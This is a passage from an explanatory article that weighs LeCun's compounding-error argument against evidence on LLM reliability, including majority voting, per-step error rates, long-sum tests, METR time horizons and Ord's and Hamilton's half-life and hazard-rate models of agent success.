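| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the last three rows to apply because even a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. But they also describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", and a stable share would put real text in the first row. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. Also, the tokens that depend on distant context are not necessarily the ones where a mistake is fatal. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation, even though that digit may depend only on the line above it.

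Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. This raised accuracy on a set of school math problems by 17.9 percentage points. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, more attempts would only produce more failures. However, independent errors tend to produce different wrong answers. Suppose 40% of attempts are right and the others split evenly among 20 wrong answers, at 3% each. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost always win the vote. Voting can therefore work even under LeCun's assumptions, so the gain doesn't refute them. It does show that a system can be more reliable than a single attempt.

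Direct measurements confirm that error rates vary, but the variation often hurts the model's performance. In the running-sum test, a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would get through 69 turns without a mistake in half of its runs. Even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, partly because of self-conditioning.

In Serval's 400-step ledger task, the risk of misjudging whether a record was a repeat rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, when the model also had to remember records from further back, while the risk of mishandling the current record stayed at 0.4% to 0.5%. Serval notes that constant and rising error rates can produce similar curves of success against length, so testing whether the rate is constant requires scoring each step.

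### Can the model repair its mistakes?

To test whether a verifier makes errors recoverable, Miranda proposes fitting both LeCun's formula and the two-state chain to the success rates of systems that use one. Their predictions differ greatly for long outputs. With ε = 0.001, LeCun's formula gives a 37% chance of success after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. In the two-state chain, if the system also has a 1% chance per step of recovering, its chance of being on track levels off at 91%.

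The truth could also lie between the two. If a system eventually repairs 99 out of 100 mistakes and the remaining one is fatal, the probability of success still declines exponentially, but the length at which it reaches 50% rises from 693 steps to about 69,000. ε in LeCun's formula should then be the rate of mistakes that the system never repairs, which can be far below the rate of all its mistakes.

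### Long sums in a single turn

Sinha and colleagues also tested how much a model can do in one reply. They gave it a list of words, each with a number in the dictionary, and asked for the total. They then searched for the longest list on which at least 80% of the answers were right. The table shows the results as of September 2025 for four models that reason before answering. The last column is the error rate per step that would produce each result under LeCun's assumptions:

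| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than about six steps, not even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, handled more than 100 steps.

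This contrast counts against LeCun's argument. A model that reasons before answering writes many more tokens than one that immediately gives a single number, so it has more chances to make a mistake, yet its answer is far more reliable. The additional tokens let it record intermediate totals, which makes each new step easy. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of the risk of error, because some tokens make later ones more accurate.

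However, the test is narrow. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could split a long list into groups, which isn't possible when each step depends on the last. The researchers also gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, while real tasks require a model to work out what to do.

### Hours of human work

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more realistic tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people took. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was about 110 minutes.

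Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

If compounding errors set a limit, these models have not reached it yet. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a task that takes 500,000 tokens, a number made up for illustration. LeCun's formula then implies about 1.4 fatal mistakes per million tokens. Programming agents run into bugs in their own code far more often than that, so most of their mistakes must be harmless or repairable.

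The exact horizons are uncertain because there are few very long tasks, and people's times on them are often estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the trend itself.

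### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its 50% horizon h would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its success rate on a task of length t would be

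0.5^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks, about a third of h for 80% success and about a seventieth of h for 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

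Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks require success at many subtasks and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had been constant, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably isn't constant. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k:

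success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows the success rates these values give:

| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
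| One tenth of h | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times h | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times h | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon would be about nine minutes with constant risk, but only about 30 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain".

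### Does the falling risk mean that agents recover?

Neither analysis recorded when agents failed during a task. Both compare success rates on different tasks, so differences between the tasks can look like a change in risk over time, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and both kinds are equally common at every length. Its overall success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks and 41% on four-hour tasks. If the risk were constant, a 72% success rate at one hour would fall to 51% at two hours and 26% at four. The average risk falls even though the agent never recovers from a mistake, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from easy ones.

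Errors in the human times could have a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that, because of these errors, the best models' true 50% horizons may be about 30% lower than measured, though the correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The errors should also lower the measured 80% horizons. Both effects make success seem to decline more gradually with task length than it really does, and a value of k below 1 also produces a more gradual decline.

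There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. Random slips therefore can't explain most of the failures near the horizon. The agent may have lacked a necessary skill or made the same mistake every time.

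The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, they would be clearly harder. With a half-life of one hour, for example, success would fall from 98% at 2 minutes to 71% at 30.

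A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean a longer rollout either. METR says its horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be solved separately. The horizons therefore don't measure whether an agent could get all 1,000 right, which would be a severe test of LeCun's formula.

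Time horizons in everyday work may be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Another comparison in the paper implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

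This gap isn't direct evidence of compounding. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, while everyday work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. An agent that misunderstands a vague request can fail at the first step, even if it carries out the rest accurately.
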